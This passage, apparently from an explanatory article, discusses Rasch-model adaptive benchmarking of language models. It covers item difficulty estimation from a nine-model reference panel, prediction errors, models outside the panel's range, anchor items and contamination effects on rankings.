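| The same, in 80 to 120 words and without commas | 21 of 40 | 0.95 | Keeps the item |

If an item is clearly too easy or too hard after 14 attempts, the search drops it and sets its reward to zero. Other items get 26 more attempts. In this category, the search keeps items with a final pass rate between 45% and 55%, with a target of 50 items. A program checks the constraints, so grading does not rely on another AI to judge the answers.

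### What the other models' answers add

The target's 21 passes could mean that the item is hard or that the target has a weakness on it. To find out which, Wang and colleagues give the item to all nine reference models, 40 times each. They keep the reference models' abilities fixed and find the difficulty at which the Rasch model best fits these models' results.

The panel's abilities at following instructions range from −1.21 to 1.05. If the nine models pass the seaside item in 74 of their 360 attempts, its difficulty is about 1.5. The target passes it about half the time, as we would expect from a model with an ability of 1.5.

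If the panel instead passes 180 of the 360 attempts, the item's difficulty is about 0. A model with an ability of 1.5 should pass the item 82% of the time. If it passes only half the time, it has a model-specific weakness of about 1.5 units on that item.

### Did stronger models get harder items?

In the main test, Wang and colleagues targeted each panel model in turn, searching for about 50 items per model in each category, and then gave all the items to all nine models. If the search finds items of the right general difficulty, the items found for stronger models should be harder for the whole panel. The table shows the rank correlation between the models' abilities and the average difficulty of their items, where 1 means the two orders are identical.

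| Category | All answers | Without the target's answers to its own items | Also without the strongest and weakest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Following constraints | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Resisting pushback | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The second column of results is more informative than the first. The search chose the items because the target passed them about half the time, so including the target's answers pulls each item's estimated difficulty towards the target's ability.

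For example, suppose eight models of ability 0 pass an item half the time, which makes its difficulty 0. Adding a target of ability 1.5 that also passes it half the time raises the estimated difficulty to about 0.15. A rank correlation depends only on order, so small shifts like this could rank the items by their targets' abilities and produce a correlation close to 1, even if every target's items were equally hard for the other models.

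The correlations stay high without those answers, so the ordering comes mostly from the other models. The last column is weaker evidence because it includes only seven models.

Wang and colleagues also checked how each target ranked among the nine models on the items found with it. The strongest model should usually come first, since items that are hard for it should be even harder for the others. Its median rank was first in following constraints, but only third in refusing harmful requests and fourth in answering harmless ones.

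This is what we would expect if the search picks up some model-specific weaknesses, because its reward does not distinguish them from general difficulty.

### When the predictions missed

Once the items have difficulties, the Rasch model can predict how often each target will pass the items that were found using that target. The average prediction should be close to 50%, and it was between 40% and 60% in 29 of the 36 combinations of target and category.

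The largest prediction error was in refusing harmful requests. The small DeepSeek-trained Llama model was predicted to pass 83% of its items on average, but the search had chosen them for pass rates near 50%, a difference of about 1.6 Rasch units. Judging by the other models' answers, these items were easy, and judging by this model's results elsewhere, it should have passed most of them. Mistral-Nemo had a similar but smaller gap, with a predicted pass rate of 71%.

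Some predictions were too low. Qwen2.5-72B was predicted to pass only 35% of the constraint items found with it, but it passed more, so it was unusually good at those items.

In their appendix, Wang and colleagues attribute the two large misses on refusal to the Rasch formula, which they think fits badly at the extremes of the scale. When most of the panel passes an item nearly every time, small changes in pass rates greatly change its estimated difficulty. The difference between 95% and 99%, for instance, is 1.7 units. This explanation has some support, since refusal was the only category in which a more flexible formula, with three numbers per item, predicted held-back answers better than the Rasch formula did.

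A model-specific weakness seems the more likely main cause of the gap, because it explains why one model would fail half the time on items that the others usually pass. A badly fitting formula could exaggerate the gap but does not explain those failures. The two explanations overlap, because the Rasch model has no term for such weaknesses and will fit badly wherever they are large.

The predictions for individual items were much less accurate than the averages. A pass rate near 50%, measured over 40 attempts, has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points from chance. The typical prediction error ranged from 14 to 34 points across the 36 combinations, averaging about 21. Independent errors combine as squares, so removing the chance error leaves about 19 points. Near a pass rate of 50%, that equals about 0.8 units of ability, while the whole panel spans only about 2.2 units in three of the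 four categories. Even with 40 attempts, a single item is therefore weak evidence of how two models compare.

### Five models from outside the panel

Wang and colleagues then tested five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, from families not on the panel. Seven of the twenty results fell outside the panel's range, and the researchers completed the search for six of them. The table compares the short adaptive test with the full bank, then shows the short test's estimate with the new items added.

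| Model and category | Panel's range | Short test | Full bank | Short test with new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-H1R-7B, refusing harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 4.91 | 3.60 | 3.12 |
| phi-4, refusing harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.76 | 2.19 | 2.80 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, refusing harmful requests | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.11 | 1.78 | 2.01 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B, answering harmless requests | −1.27 to 0.81 | −1.81 | −2.20 | −2.34 |
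| Falcon-H1R-7B, following constraints | −1.25 to 0.96 | 1.28 | 1.38 | 1.99 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, resisting pushback | −2.44 to 2.18 | 1.78 | 3.13 | 2.35 |

The new items reduced the average gap between the short test and the full bank from 0.68 to 0.48, but increased it for phi-4 and for Falcon on constraints. The full bank is only a rough guide here, since it has few items that suit models outside the panel's range.

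The last row shows that the short test can miss a model that needs new items. The test placed Phi-4-reasoning-plus at 1.78, well inside the panel's range, so in ordinary use the search might never have started. A limit on answer length also cut the model off in 48.5% of its attempts at following constraints. It passed far less often when this happened, so its score in that category is probably too low.

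The reported standard errors are far too small to reflect these disagreements. For phi-4, the short test with new items gave 2.80 with a standard error of 0.048, while the full bank with the same new items gave 2.26, eleven standard errors lower. The standard errors assume that the Rasch model is exactly right, so they leave out any uncertainty from model-specific strengths and weaknesses.

The panel's answers give each new item a fair difficulty, but the search may still have selected the item because the target is unusually bad at it. If many of the 50 new items are like this, a strong model's estimated ability will be too low. A builder could check for this by scoring the model only on items found with other models of similar strength.

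### A weak panel and a single number

All nine reference models are open and much weaker than the leading systems of late 2026, so the whole panel may fail every attempt at an item that a frontier model passes half the time. Given the panel's abilities at following constraints, an item of difficulty 5 would produce about three passes in 360 attempts, and an item of difficulty 7 would usually produce none. Without any passes, the panel's results would not show how hard the item is. Fluid Benchmarking has the same problem with its hardest items. In the six completed searches, only 13 of 303 new items had this problem or its opposite, but the targets were small models too.

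The choice of reference models also affects the scale. When Wang and colleagues removed one reference model at a time and refitted the difficulties, the typical item's difficulty changed by only about 0.1 units, and the removed model's estimated ability never changed by more than 0.082. But the typical shift in difficulty was 2.5 to 3.6 times what chance would produce, and a few items shifted by more than 10 units. A score based on many items is therefore much more reliable than any single item's difficulty.

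One ability score per category may also be too few. A model that is good at limiting its word count but bad at avoiding commas gets a single score for following constraints. Wang and colleagues tried giving each model two or three abilities, but this made predictions of held-back answers much worse. With only nine models, there is too little variety to estimate several abilities reliably.

A larger group of models makes the differences easier to see. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* adds a term for each pair of model and item, much like ε, and fits it to 1,348 models' answers to BIG-Bench Hard. Part of the pattern depended on which answer was correct, such as "Yes" or "No". Two models' totals differed by 14 correct answers out of 5,761, but the models moved hundreds of places in the rankings, in opposite directions, when the researchers removed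 the estimated effect of the correct answer.

### Keeping scores comparable as a test grows

When Wang and colleagues add new items, they leave the difficulties of the old ones unchanged. Psychometricians call the old items anchors because they keep the scale from shifting.

Without anchors, a model's score could change even if the model did not. Suppose a builder replaces the panel with stronger models whose average ability is 2 on the old scale, refits everything, and again sets the panel's average to zero. A model that used to score 1.5 now scores −0.5. If the builder keeps the anchors' difficulties fixed, the new panel averages 2 and the older model stays at 1.5.

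In *Growing Pains*, Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026) test this approach on benchmarks that grow one dataset at a time. They first fit a statistical model to a group of reference models' answers on one dataset and choose a small set of representative questions as anchors. When another dataset arrives, they estimate its questions' properties without changing the existing anchors, then choose anchors from it too. A new model answers only the anchors, the method predicts its accuracy on the other questions, and the older models don't have to be retested.

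They simulated this growth with 395 models on the six Open LLM Leaderboard benchmarks and 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error stayed low as they added more datasets. The table compares the predicted rankings with the rankings based on all the questions.

| Questions per dataset | Rank correlation, random questions | Rank correlation, fixed anchors |
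|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard, 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Leaderboard, 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Leaderboard, 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| MMLU, 10 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| MMLU, 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| MMLU, 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The anchors helped most when there were few questions. With 50 or more per subject on MMLU, they ranked models no better than random questions did. Refitting everything each time was about as accurate as keeping the anchors fixed, but took more computation with every new dataset. Choosing the questions with the highest discrimination as anchors worked much worse, because they covered only a narrow part of the range.

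Habba and colleagues also found that the method needs many reference models. On the leaderboard, results were unstable with 25 and became reliable at about 100, although 25 were enough on MMLU. Dynamic Boundary Evaluation uses only nine. It can work with fewer because it estimates just one number per item, but collecting 40 answers from one model does not make up for having few models.

The same idea can link whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from Epoch AI, puts existing results on one scale, so that people can compare models tested on different benchmarks years apart.

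Anchors work only if they are equally difficult for models of equal ability. A leak breaks this condition, because a model trained on an anchor is more likely to answer it correctly than its ability predicts. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, looked for this effect by ranking 47 public models on original questions and again on paraphrases. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect serious leaks, since a model that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions fell 17 places on GSM8K.

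This is reassuring for rankings of models from the same period, but less so for comparisons over time. If leaked anchors become half a unit easier for every new model, the new models keep their order but all gain half a unit on the older ones. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) points out that fitting the link to all the anchors together requires only that they remain stable as a group. That helps when some anchors get easier and others get harder, but a leak makes them all easier. A builder could give new models both the original anchors and paraphrased copies, and replace any anchor whose original wording has become noticeably easier.
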